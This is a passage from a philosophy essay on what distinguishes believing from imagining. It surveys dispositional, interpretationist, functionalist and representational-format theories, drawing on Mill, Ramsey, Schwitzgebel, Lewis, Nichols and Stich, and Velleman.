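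Mill's better reply is that he was asking what the difference is "to our minds". The woman on the train does not have to wait and see whether she gets off to find out that she remembers locking the door. People can usually tell whether they are remembering or making something up, while a glass's fragility involves no such awareness. A dispositionalist may say that one of the woman's dispositions is to tell herself "I locked it" when she thinks about the door. This partly answers Mill, but it is natural to think that she tells herself so *because* she already takes it to be true.

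According to an encyclopedia entry on belief, Bain later assigned the act of believing to the intellect instead of the will, but still counted will and emotion among its causes. This revised view, which distinguishes belief from its causes, is closer to Mill's. *Alexander Bain on Belief* (Wernham, 1986) refers readers to a fuller study, "Bain's Recantation".

### Ramsey at the crossroads

Frank Ramsey avoided Bain's problem with the energetic walker. In a 1926 paper, he argued that we should measure a belief by the choices it leads a person to make. He did not think we could measure it by the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

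His example was a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right. She sets off along it and notices a man in a distant field who would know the way. Suppose that the wrong road would add 60 minutes to her journey, and let *p* be her degree of belief that she is on the right one. If she carries on without asking, she can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes, so asking the man is worthwhile only if the detour takes less time than that. If the longest detour she would accept is 15 minutes, then (1 − *p*) × 60 = 15, so *p* is 0.75. If she would accept only 3 minutes, *p* is 0.95.

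In *The Nature of Believing*, a paper of the early 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used readiness to act to explain how belief differs from mere thought. He held that a person believes a proposition when she has it in mind and is disposed to act as if it were true. If he was right, Mill would never have found this difference by comparing one idea with another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several dispositions that philosophers have connected with a belief. The believer will assent when someone states it, show surprise if it turns out to be false, accept the consequences she sees it has, and rely on it in her plans. A person can have all these dispositions while asleep. Dispositionalists can therefore easily explain Harry's standing opinion of plaid ties, which those who took belief to be a feeling found hard to explain.

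### Desires, hemlock and secrets

Roderick Chisholm's objection about the rain and the umbrella applies to the traveller too. Her 15 minutes show that her degree of belief is 0.75 only if she minds losing an hour. If she likes country walks, she may not bother to ask even when she has no idea which road is right. Ramsey knew this and devised a method for working out a person's desires and degrees of belief together from a large enough set of her choices. But anyone who uses the method has to know some of her beliefs, namely what she thinks she is choosing between.

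Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, give a more dramatic example. Most people who thought that a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it. Socrates was sure that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. His belief was an ordinary one, but his attitudes to death and to the laws of Athens were different from most people's.

Some beliefs do not show in behaviour. A newly paralysed person may believe that it is raining and do nothing about it. A Muscovite in 1937 may think that Stalin's purges are wrong and carefully hide it. An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice, though nothing he does is ever likely to depend on it.

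The usual answer is that these people would act if circumstances were different. The Muscovite would speak out if it were safe. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it will not break if someone drops the box. But a political thaw would also change what some people believe. Another Muscovite, who sincerely approves of the purges in 1937, might come to condemn them once the newspapers were free to report what had happened. He too would speak out if it were safe, but he does not now believe that the purges are wrong. To exclude him, the dispositionalist has to add that the first Muscovite would speak out *without changing his mind*, which means without changing what he believes.

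The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nancy Cartwright's point that even respectable laws of physics often hold only if nothing interferes. A dispositionalist may say the same about the link between belief and action and decline to list everything that could interfere. That is reasonable if she only wants to describe what believers are like, but it is not enough to define belief entirely in terms of outward behaviour, because the things that interfere include the person's other beliefs.

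### Schwitzgebel's revision

Eric Schwitzgebel gave up that hope and kept the rest of the theory. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he explains that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when she wants one and to say "yes" if asked. She is also disposed to feel surprise if she finds no beer, whether or not she shows it, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions to feel and to infer are as much a part of the belief as the dispositions to act. The cautious Muscovite is then no longer a problem, because he silently condemns the purges and feels disgust when he reads the news.

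Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. A shy person tends to avoid parties and to blush when strangers speak to her, but she may be bold with old friends. Shyness has a typical pattern, which people match more or less closely. Each belief also has a typical pattern, which he calls a dispositional stereotype, and to believe something is to match its pattern closely enough.

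People can therefore half believe things. Schwitzgebel describes a man who sincerely says that women are as intelligent as men and defends the claim passionately. Yet he is surprised when a woman makes a clever remark in a meeting, and he needs more evidence to be convinced that a woman is clever than that a man is. He matches the pattern for believing in equality in some ways but not in others. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how the man speaks, feels and judges people, there is nothing left to find out about whether he believes in it.

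Forgetting is also gradual. At college Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Years later he could not have recalled it but could have picked it out of a list, and later still he could not have done even that. Any date given for the end of the belief would be arbitrary. He expects children to acquire beliefs gradually too. If so, different tests of when infants know that hidden objects still exist may give different ages even if none of the tests is faulty.

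Half-belief matters for Mill's method because he looked for belief by attending to what passed through his own mind. If Schwitzgebel is right, the man in the meeting could examine his thoughts honestly and still be wrong about what he believes, since the evidence would be in how he treats his colleagues.

The revised account no longer explains belief in terms of anything simpler, because some of its terms already involve belief. Concluding that there is beer in the house means coming to believe it. Being surprised that the fridge is empty means, roughly, finding that things are not as one believed. Schwitzgebel can say that he never set out to remove such terms, and his account explains how a believer differs from someone who merely imagines a full fridge. But it does not refute the claim that nobody can define belief without using the notion of belief or others very close to it.

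### Moore and Botterill's criticism

Moore and Botterill think Schwitzgebel runs together several different conditions. Someone who can pick a forgotten name out of a list still has it stored in memory but has trouble recalling it. Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but does not defend the idea in debates, and Moore and Botterill say he has two conflicting beliefs. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He complains to his wife and plans another route, but the next morning he drives to the bridge as usual. Perhaps his old belief was still guiding him, or perhaps it was only habit. If we say only that each of these people partly matches a pattern, we miss how the cases differ.

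This shows that there is more to learn about Ben, but Schwitzgebel takes no view about what underlies the dispositions, so he can accept any explanation of why Ben drove to the bridge. Moore and Botterill allow that finding a stored representation would not always settle what a person "really believes". The two sides then differ mainly over whether to use "belief" for the pattern of dispositions or for what produces it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on whom Moore and Botterill draw, use it for the stored representation.

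Moore and Botterill's other, more fundamental argument is that most beliefs have no typical pattern of behaviour. A person who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning pulls up the duvet if she wants more sleep and jumps out of bed if she has a train to catch. She might do something else at an airport or on a battlefield, and a list of everything the belief disposes people to do would never end. Many beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, dispose most people to do nothing except perhaps answer a quiz question. The belief that there is beer in the fridge makes a good example only because so many people like beer. Moore and Botterill compare the dispositionalist to someone who tries to define the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes on foot, by car or with a limp.

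The length of the list is not a serious problem in itself, because a short rule can cover endlessly many cases. Braithwaite's phrase "as if it were true" suggests such a rule. A person who believes that it is 6.30 is disposed to do whatever would get her what she wants if it *were* 6.30 and her other beliefs were true. This gives the sleeper, the commuter and the soldier something in common, but it doesn't answer Chisholm, because it still mentions wants and other beliefs.

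Moore and Botterill themselves hold that beliefs "are not attitudes, they are information". But stored information is not enough for belief, since a person who knows *Henry IV* by heart has a great deal stored in memory about Falstaff and believes none of it. Moore and Botterill recognise elsewhere in the paper that a representation is a belief only if it has the right sort of influence on what the person does, thinks and feels. Effects are therefore again part of the account of what belief is, though they are now the effects of a stored representation.

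### Prediction and interpretation

Chisholm's objection is strongest against attempts to define beliefs one at a time. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson begin instead with a whole person and ask which set of beliefs and desires would make sense of everything she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their approach interpretationism.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what someone will do. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics. We can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill because we know what hearts are for. Or we can suppose that a person has certain beliefs and desires and expect her to act rationally on them, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food, physics and biology do little to explain how these actions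 are connected. They make sense together if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. In Dennett's view, having that belief is just behaving in a way that fits such a pattern, provided that we can't predict the behaviour as easily without mentioning beliefs. Philosophers can apply the same test to language models.

Davidson imagines meeting a being whose language is unknown to us. To translate its words, we would have to work out at the same time what it believes and what it wants. He thinks a being has beliefs if someone could in principle do this. His standard is stricter than Dennett's. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess computer has beliefs about its opponent's plans, but a chess computer doesn't use a language that Davidson's interpreter could translate.

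Interpretationists can explain why Socrates' belief about the hemlock led him to do something so unusual, since they ascribe that belief to him along with his other opinions and his wishes. On their view, a believer is something we can predict by treating it as a believer. An interpreter can start doing this without a definition of belief, though the account may sound circular. She only needs to work out, for example, what it would be sensible to do if a hurricane were coming and one wanted to survive it.

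Dennett's condition about ease of prediction has an odd result. Suppose engineers discover a short formula that predicts every move of a chess computer that had baffled them. The machine has not changed, yet it seems that it no longer has beliefs, or never had any. Dennett could say that the pattern in its play is real whether or not there is a simpler description. But he would then need another reason to deny beliefs to very simple devices whose behaviour also fits such a pattern.

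Both philosophers accept that two sets of beliefs and desires may sometimes explain a person's behaviour equally well, and that there is then no fact about which set is correct. This is plausible for the man who is surprised by clever women. One interpreter may say he believes in equality but has bad habits of attention, and another that he doubts it but wants to be fair. It is much less plausible for a Muscovite who has learned to hide his opinion so well that he would not reveal it under any circumstances. His neighbours could explain everything he does by supposing he approves of the purges. But he lies awake thinking they are wrong, so it is hard to accept that there is no fact about what he believes.

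### Rudolfo

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, to show what these theories have in common. Rudolfo settles in the United States, where he becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. He behaves, and is disposed to behave, just as a human being would. It seems natural to say that he believes that tax returns are normally due on April 15 and that a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is inside his head.

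If this is right, belief does not require any particular inner workings. Rudolfo might have no sentences or pictures in his head, and perhaps no brain. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can then attribute beliefs to an infant, a dog or a machine without first finding out how it works.

These theories give up much of belief's power to explain action. People ordinarily suppose that Rudolfo files his clients' returns on time because of an inner state, his belief about the deadline. If his belief is only the pattern of what he does and would do, citing it tells us little more than that we would expect him to file on time. It does rule out that he filed on time by luck, just as we learn something when we hear that a vase broke because it was fragile and not because someone took a hammer to it. But the detailed explanation has to come from whatever is inside him, which these theories deliberately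 leave out.

Learning how Rudolfo works inside could also change our minds about whether he has beliefs. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list prepared by its programmers. Suppose Rudolfo works like that. He says that a return filed on April 20 is late, but he has not inferred this from the deadline, because he never infers anything. Many people would then stop saying that he believes it. A strict interpretationist could insist that he does, since his behaviour still fits the pattern. Schwitzgebel could disagree, because he counts drawing conclusions among the relevant dispositions. He also counts feelings, so even if Rudolfo behaves exactly like a human, he does not fully match Schwitzgebel's pattern if he acts surprised but feels nothing.

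Suppose Rudolfo talks about the day he left his planet and about Falstaff. He mentions his departure on official forms, corrects people who get the date wrong and never treats Falstaff's adventures as history. By Bain's standard he believes only in his departure, and Mill would have agreed. Mill would then have asked how the two differ for Rudolfo himself when he sits quietly and thinks of each. If belief consists only of behaviour and dispositions to behave, the two might not differ for him at all, and he would still believe only in his departure.

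## Belief as a functional role

Functionalists agree with Bain that a thought's effects help determine whether it is a belief. They add that its causes and the way it combines with other thoughts matter too. They also identify the belief with something inside the person, unlike the theories that counted Rudolfo as a believer. On their view, the same representation can be a belief in one mind and a daydream in another, depending on its functional role.

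The woman on the train represents her door as locked because she turned the key. This representation, together with her belief that the cleaner has no key, led her to conclude that the cleaner can't get in. It also keeps her in her seat. Another passenger is daydreaming out of boredom that she locked her own door. She concludes nothing about cleaners from the daydream, and it wouldn't stop her getting off to check. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's similar account of belief's usual role, evidence typically produces a belief, the belief guides action, and people treat what they believe as settled when they reason.

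Functionalists think the difference between believing something and only imagining it lies in how the thought connects with the rest of the mind. They think Mill was wrong to look for it by comparing his idea of Lafayette with his idea of Falstaff. To them, this is like weighing and measuring two identical bricks to find out why the one holding a door open is a doorstop and the one in a wall is not.

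These connections are hard to describe without mentioning belief. The woman relied on another belief, about the cleaner's key, to draw her conclusion.

### Defining several terms at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, used a detective story to show how terms can be defined by the roles they pick out. The detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and as the bomb went off, X fired three shots into the study. The detective never defines "X", "Y" or "Z", but the guests understand him, because each letter stands for whoever did what the story says that person did. He could just as well have begun "There are three people such that ...". If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people,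 they must conclude that X is Plum.

Lewis thought that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning in the same way, from a story everyone knows. The story consists of platitudes about what puts people into mental states, how these states affect one another and what people do as a result. A very small part of it might go like this:

1. When rain falls in front of a person's open eyes, she tends to believe that it is raining.
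2. When umbrellas keep people dry in front of her open eyes, she tends to believe that umbrellas keep off rain.
3. When a soaking has chilled her, she tends to want to stay dry.
4. When she believes that it is raining, believes that umbrellas keep off rain and wants to stay dry, she tends to take an umbrella when she goes out.

Lewis treated belief as a single relation between people and contents, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. One variable can therefore replace "believes" wherever it occurs, and another can replace "wants". If we put *x* for believing and *y* for wanting, and state that there are two such relations, we get what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, after the same Frank Ramsey who described the traveller at the crossroads:

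∃*x* ∃*y* ∀*p* [ (Rain(*p*) → *x*(*p*, *r*)) & (Shown(*p*) → *x*(*p*, *u*)) & (Soaked(*p*) → *y*(*p*, *d*)) & ((*x*(*p*, *r*) & *x*(*p*, *u*) & *y*(*p*, *d*)) → Takes(*p*)) ]

Here *p* is any person, and the arrow means "tends to cause". The letters *r*, *u* and *d* stand for the contents that it is raining, that umbrellas keep off rain and that *p* stays dry. "Rain", "Shown" and "Soaked" are the circumstances in the first three platitudes, and "Takes" means that *p* takes an umbrella when she goes out. In words, there are two relations, *x* and *y*, such that rain in front of a person's eyes tends to put her in relation *x* to the content that it is raining, and so on for the other platitudes. Belief is whatever *x* must be, and desire whatever *y* must be, for all of this to be true.

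Chisholm had objected that anyone who defines the belief that it is raining by the act of taking an umbrella must mention the desire to stay dry, and that defining this desire means mentioning beliefs again. Lewis's definition avoids this circle because it uses neither "belief" nor "desire". It mentions rain, eyes, soakings and umbrellas, which we already understand, and defines *x* and *y* together by their links to these things and to each other. Similarly, we can't find *x* from *x* + *y* = 10 or *x* − *y* = 4 alone, but the two equations together give *x* = 7 and *y* = 3. People who enjoy getting wet are no longer a problem either, because they lack the desire that platitude 4 requires.

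Imagining does not fit the formula, because putting "imagines" for *x* makes platitudes 1 and 4 false. People who see rain don't usually go on to imagine that it is raining, and people don't take umbrellas against imaginary rain. Still, four platitudes are far too few to single out belief. When a woman sees rain, it also *looks* to her as if it is raining, and "it looks to her as if" would fit *x* about as well as "she believes that". We could exclude it by adding that *x* continues after she shuts her eyes. Lewis would have added every platitude of this kind, and he required that only one set of states fit them.

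Some of the platitudes are probably wrong, so Lewis required only that the states fit most of them. In the example, belief and desire might be the relations that make at least three of the four platitudes true.

Lewis pointed out that nobody ever introduced the word "belief" by telling such a story. He called the story a myth, but a good one if our words mean what they would mean if it were true. He admitted that he hadn't tested this. His one piece of evidence was that many platitudes about the mind sound true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers have found it plausible to define mental states by behaviour. On his view, if the platitudes were mostly false, nobody would believe anything. Philosophers known as eliminativists think that "belief", like "witch", names nothing.

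The definition also relates a person to a content, such as that it is raining, without explaining what gives anything inside her that content. This doesn't matter for Mill's question, because he compared believing and imagining the same thing. If the method works for the full set of platitudes, we can say how belief differs from imagining without using the notion of belief, and in that sense belief is not primitive.

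### The belief box and the tea party

Lewis's definition allows anything to occupy the role. Jerry Fodor and many others in cognitive science think that representations stored in the mind do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that stores, in its machine language, the sentence "the chemical formula for water is H2O". If someone asks what elements water contains, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to work out an answer. According to Fodor, people do something similar with sentences in an inner language, and those ready for such use are in the "belief box". In this metaphor, a sentence can move unchanged from the desire box to the belief box, as when a man hoping for rain looks out of the window and sees it.

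The box metaphor is more useful when a theory has several boxes. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich start with a belief box and a desire box, which need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. They then add a "Possible World Box", which stores representations of what the world would be like if certain assumptions were true.

Their main evidence is children's pretend play. The psychologist Alan Leslie (1994) held pretend tea parties with two-year-olds. The child pretends to fill two toy cups with juice or tea from a bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it, puts it back beside the other and asks the child to point to the empty cup. Two-year-olds point to the one he turned over, even though they know both cups have been dry all along.

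On Nichols and Stich's account, the child puts the game's premise, that this is a tea party, into the Possible World Box, and soon adds that both cups are full. Her ordinary beliefs go in too, except for those that conflict with the game. So she leaves out her belief that the cups are dry but can still use her belief that liquid falls out of upturned cups. When she sees the experimenter turn one over, she concludes that this cup is now empty, by the same kind of inference she would use if the tea were real. The conclusion stays in the Possible World Box, which is why she doesn't look for a puddle.

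Working out which beliefs conflict with a new premise is hard, but people do it whenever something surprises them. For example, Nichols believes his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her. When he hears the bear hit the floor and the baby giggle, he immediately changes several beliefs and leaves the rest alone. Nichols and Stich assume that the same process operates in pretence, and admit that nobody knows how it works.

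The upturned cup gives a neater comparison than Lafayette and Falstaff because the child believes and pretends the same thing, that the cup is empty. She believes it because the cup really is empty, and she pretends it because the pretend tea has gone. Her belief goes with the belief that the other cup is empty too, so neither would be any use to her if she were really thirsty. Her pretence goes with the other cup's being full in the game.

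Adults keep pretence and belief apart just as easily. Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out scenes, including dinner in a fancy restaurant. When asked whether they had ever got confused and thought they were really in a restaurant, all of them said no. One student, playing a waiter, pretended to bring a diner a Japanese sword to cut his lamb chops and then to behead the diner's companion with it by accident. Nothing the student knew about restaurants implied this, so Nichols and Stich had to add a process for making things up to their theory.

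These results show that people can reason from a premise without believing it, but they don't prove that the mind has a separate store for such premises. Leslie thinks that a child who pretends must have the concept of pretending, so that she represents the tea *as* something she pretends. Friedman and Leslie (2007) criticise accounts like Nichols and Stich's for implying that young children recognise other people's pretence only as a kind of behaviour. Peter Langland-Hassan goes further and denies that imagining is a separate attitude. Chasid (2025) illustrates Langland-Hassan's view with the example of Mary, who reads a novel in which Bernie Sanders is president. On this view, when Mary imagines that Sanders is president, she is simply judging that he is president *in the novel*. In other cases, imagining might be a desire or an intention.

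If he is right, the child at the tea party may simply believe that the cup is empty in the game. Mill's comparison would then fail, because believing and imagining would have different contents. This is plausible for novels and games, because people can be right or wrong about what happens in them. It is less plausible for a woman who idly pictures a stranger beside a canal, since there is no story for her to have a belief about.

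### Velleman's elephant

A functional role has many parts, and some of them may not distinguish belief from imagining. Braithwaite relied on the believer's disposition to act as if the content were true. In a 2000 essay, David Velleman replied that people also act as if what they imagine were true.

His main example is a child playing at being an elephant. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, quotes his description of how the child imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears, and then waits to "see how he is disposed to behave". The child might imagine a pail of water in front of him, wish for a drink and lower his arm, as a trunk, towards a chair. A handout for a Harvard course, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), gives other cases. Someone imagines telling his boss what he can do with his report and says the words out loud. A man in a metal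 cage hanging high above the ground knows the cage is secure, but he imagines falling and clings to the bars.

Velleman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Believing something and imagining it both involve regarding it as true, whereas wanting it involves regarding it as something to be *made* true.
2. Believing and imagining dispose people to act in the same way.
3. So the difference between them is not in how they affect action.
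4. It must then be in how they arise and change.
5. People form and revise beliefs in ways that are designed to make them true, and they don't do this with what they imagine.
6. So a belief is a state of regarding something as true that aims at getting it right.

The aim need not be conscious. Velleman allowed that it might belong to processes, such as perception, that evolution or education has shaped to track the truth.

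Most critics attack the claim about action (2). Nichols and Stich would say that a child pretending to be an elephant wants to behave somewhat as an elephant would and believes that an elephant would put its trunk in the pail, so imagination does not move the child directly. Velleman thought this made the child "depressingly unchildlike", more like an impersonator than someone lost in a game. He also pointed out that children are usually better than adults at pretending, though they are less clear about what is real.

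Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, raises a different objection to Nichols and Stich's account. Using a pen as a gun, he can pretend to be a student who shoots a professor over a bad grade, but he has never believed that he would shoot anyone over a grade. Nichols and Stich could answer that he is copying a character in the imagined scene and doesn't need a belief about what he himself would do.

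Even if imagining moves the child directly, it doesn't follow that it moves him as a belief would. O'Brien argues that imagination depends on belief for its effects on action. To use his arm as a trunk and a chair as a pail, the child must believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach. She adds that if she came to believe she was an elephant, she would try to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed, none of which she does when she imagines it.

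Van Leeuwen argues that beliefs can guide action in any situation, and that they also determine when people act on something else, such as what they imagine. His example is a game he played at about the age of eight with his friend Chris, in which sticks were swords and they fought monsters. Chris walked into a muddy field and shouted that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," Chris said, and Van Leeuwen forgot about the monsters and pulled him out. What Van Leeuwen imagined had guided him only as long as he believed that they were playing, and merely imagining that Chris was really stuck would not have ended the game.

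An obvious objection to the claim that believing and imagining have the same effects on action is that people who imagine a bear on the table don't run away. Velleman replied that these people also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. But if believing and imagining had equal power to move people, we would expect them to act on the imagining about as often as on the belief. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* raises a similar difficulty, which seems to me decisive against the claim that their effects are the same.

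### Regulation for truth

The last steps of Velleman's argument do not depend on the claim about action, because beliefs might differ from imaginings both in how they affect action and in how people form and revise them.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, contrast belief with assumption. A person adopts an assumption because it is useful in an argument and drops it when it stops being useful, whereas her beliefs depend on her evidence. Shah and Velleman no longer think this is the whole difference. Wishful thinking affects some beliefs, so evidence can't control them completely. Yet when someone asks herself *whether* to believe something, only its truth seems to count. If a president announces that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener who wonders whether to believe it has to consider whether Iraq is doing so, not whether the belief would be pleasant.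 A loose connection between belief and evidence would not explain why she considers only whether the claim is true. Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief also includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

Wedgwood holds a similar view, which is awkward for functionalists because a list of causes and effects describes what happens in a mind, not what should happen. Functionalists might reply that people usually give up a belief when they find it to be false, and that this is the only standard we need. Shah and Velleman would say that this describes how people treat their beliefs but doesn't explain why they are right to treat them that way.

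Control by evidence does not seem to be enough for belief either. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* gives the example of a history student whose teacher tells her to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. She imagines only what she thinks happened, but her imagining is still not a belief. One reply is that she is only forming mental pictures, which is not a way of regarding anything as true. Vermaire (2025), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, also denies that an aim at truth guides people when they draw conclusions from evidence.

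Glüer and Wikforss recommend using the full functional role of belief, including its part in reasoning. That part could be the one described in Nichols and Stich's model. The child at the tea party uses her beliefs about liquids in the game, but she doesn't use what she pretends as a premise in reasoning about the real cups. At most, she comes to believe something about what would be the case *if* there were tea. Van Leeuwen found the same one-way dependence in how people act. A believed content is available for any purpose unless something excludes it, whereas an imagined one is available only within the game or daydream it belongs to. This difference in use is a good candidate for the distinction between belief and imagination that Mill was looking for.

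### Laws instead of platitudes

Lewis took the role of belief from what everybody knows about the mind, but Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think psychologists have to discover it. They hold that a person who believes something stands in a certain relation to a structured representation, and that the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what that relation is. Philosophers call this kind of view psychofunctionalism.

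Some of the laws Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have in mind concern the discomfort, or dissonance, that people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do the very dull task of turning knobs, and then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. They paid some of them $20 for this and others $1. Those who got $1 later said they had liked the task more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good reason to tell a small lie, but $1 was not. People who had lied for $1 therefore had evidence that they were bad, which conflicted with their belief that they were good. They resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, so that they hadn't really lied.

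A simpler explanation is that someone who remembers praising a task for a dollar may infer that she must have liked it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the process is unconscious, and they cite a related experiment on people with amnesia. People who choose between two items they had ranked almost equally tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards, and this happened even with patients who could not form new conscious memories. These patients could hardly have reasoned from a choice they had forgotten. But the choice might instead have revealed a slight preference that the first ranking missed, in which case nobody needed to change their mind.

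Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's other example, about storage, is what psychologists call the sleeper effect. A reader who sees a false rumour about a politician in a newspaper she distrusts may reject it immediately but find it more convincing weeks later. They take this to show that the rumour stays in memory as a belief, loses its link to the newspaper and grows stronger. A disposition, they argue, would not grow stronger while unexercised. However, the reader might have stored the rumour without believing it, and come to believe it only after forgetting where she read it. The effect is therefore better evidence for their view that people store representations than for their view that the rumour was a belief from the start.

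Their case against dispositionalism rests partly on what causes action. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. They argue that a disposition to fetch an umbrella likewise produces no action until a mental event triggers it, and that the best candidate for this event is the activation of a representation. If the dispositionalist accepts this, the representation plays the role we expect beliefs to play.

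Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a card-sorting experiment in which people asked to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. These are the same cards, so both groups were disposed to make the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by how the two groups represented the task. A dispositionalist could truthfully say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this only restates the result.

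Schwitzgebel could still reserve the word "belief" for the dispositions, as he could in reply to Moore and Botterill. But scientists usually identify a thing with whatever explains its behaviour, as chemists did when they identified water with H2O.

But suppose that Rudolfo reasons from evidence, acts on his conclusions and feels no discomfort when he turns out to be wrong. He has beliefs by Lewis's platitudes, but if the laws of dissonance are part of what belief *is*, he has none, because he is more open-minded than we are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that their laws define only human belief, but we would then still want to know what his beliefs and ours have in common. Lewis's broader role answers that question better, even if psychologists can say much more about how humans fill it.

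### What a follower of Mill can still say

A follower of Mill could accept all of this but still object that it describes only what belief does, not what it is to the believer. A woman who remembers locking her door doesn't seem to notice a pattern of causes and effects.

To the complaint that a functional role tells us only what belief does, Lewis replies that the role identifies a state that also has a nature of its own. The detective tells the guests what X did, and X turns out to be Plum, about whom there is much more to know. Similarly, if belief is by definition the state with a certain role, and physiologists find that a certain neural state has that role in humans, then belief in humans is that neural state. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that each belief will match one kind of neural state, and expect psychology rather than physiology to describe what has the role. On either view,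 there is an answer to what belief is, but we cannot find it by introspection.

Functionalists can also explain how belief seems to the believer. Lewis allowed that the platitudes might include some about how reliably people know their own minds. The woman's state might then be a belief partly because it leads her to think, without checking anything, that she remembers and isn't making it up. Nichols and Stich do not claim to know how people recognise their own beliefs and pretences. But if a process simply registered which store a representation was in, she could learn from it that she believed something, but not how the store worked. Her belief would then seem to her to have no parts, as Mill reported.

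Conviction, like the taste of salt, may have a felt quality that no functional role can capture, but Russell's tea drinker suggests that this quality is not what makes every belief a belief.

Delusions are a different problem, because they seem to have only part of the functional role of belief. A man may insist, against all the evidence, that a double has replaced his wife, but never look for her or call the police. Van Leeuwen interviewed a woman with severe obsessive compulsive disorder who had felt she must say prayers in sequences of five to prevent car accidents and other disasters in her family. She said she knew the disasters wouldn't happen. A follower of Mill might say that each of these people either has the extra element or lacks it, and that we cannot tell which from a partial role.

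Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe several ways to deal with states that resist evidence. Some philosophers drop the requirement that beliefs respond to evidence, so that delusions count as beliefs. Others treat such states as a separate kind of attitude. Still others think these states do respond to evidence, but that something else, such as the need to protect one's self-image, hides the response. If so, a person should become easier to persuade once the threat to their self-image has gone, which psychologists could test.

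Lewis's theory also allows that the man may believe his wife has gone, even though the belief has few of its usual effects. The theory identifies a belief by the role it normally plays in a species or a person. A state can sometimes fail to play that role and still be a belief, just as a failing heart is still a heart. Van Leeuwen says the obsessive thoughts have taken on more of the role of belief than imaginings usually have, but not all of it. A functionalist can accept that description and deny that there is any further fact about whether the woman really believed in the disasters. A follower of Mill has to say there is such a fact, even though the woman's own account of what she thought, felt and did has not revealed it.

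## Whether the format of a representation can make it a belief

Functionalists look for the difference between believing and imagining in how a mind uses a representation. Someone who agreed with Mill that a belief and an imagining must differ in themselves might look at the representation instead. Perhaps minds keep beliefs in one format and mere thoughts in another, as an office might keep signed contracts on paper and drafts on a computer. A scientist who could read the representations in a woman's brain could then tell from the format that she believes her door is locked, without finding out what she does with the thought.

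### Sentences, maps and pictures

Fodor thought that beliefs are sentences in an inner language, and he argued for this from the way people can recombine their thoughts. Suppose that a creature goes into one internal state when there is food nearby and into another when there is food nearby and it is raining (an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). No two of the creature's internal states have any parts in common. Fodor argued that human beliefs can't be like this. People can believe indefinitely many things, including some that hardly anyone has considered, such as that elephants despise bowling. And anyone who can think that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi repudiated his rival Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We would expect both facts if people build thoughts out of reusable parts, as they build sentences out of words.

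This argument gives good reason to think that thoughts have parts, but less reason to think that the parts form sentences, because maps have parts too. A mapmaker with one symbol for a river and another for a mountain can show either one north of the other. With a few more symbols, she can make any number of maps. Elisabeth Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, accepts that maps can be true or false but argues that their parts combine differently from those of sentences. In "the mountain is snowy", the words "is snowy" are incomplete until a name fills the gap. Symbols on a map don't complete one another, but each contributes by its position, so each has some spatial relation to all the others.

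Suppose a hiker believes that a river and a coast run from east to west, with the coast 60 km north of the river. She also believes that a mountain stands 15 km north of the river, and that an oasis lies 12 km east and 5 km north of the mountain. She then learns that the mountain is really 20 km north of the river. To correct her beliefs, she moves one symbol if she stores them as a map, or changes one number if she stores them as a list of sentences.

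| | Before | Map, after moving one symbol | List, after changing one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain to river | 15 km | 20 km | 20 km |
| Mountain to coast | 45 km | 40 km | 45 km |
| Mountain to oasis | 13 km, east-north-east | 12 km, due east | 13 km, east-north-east |

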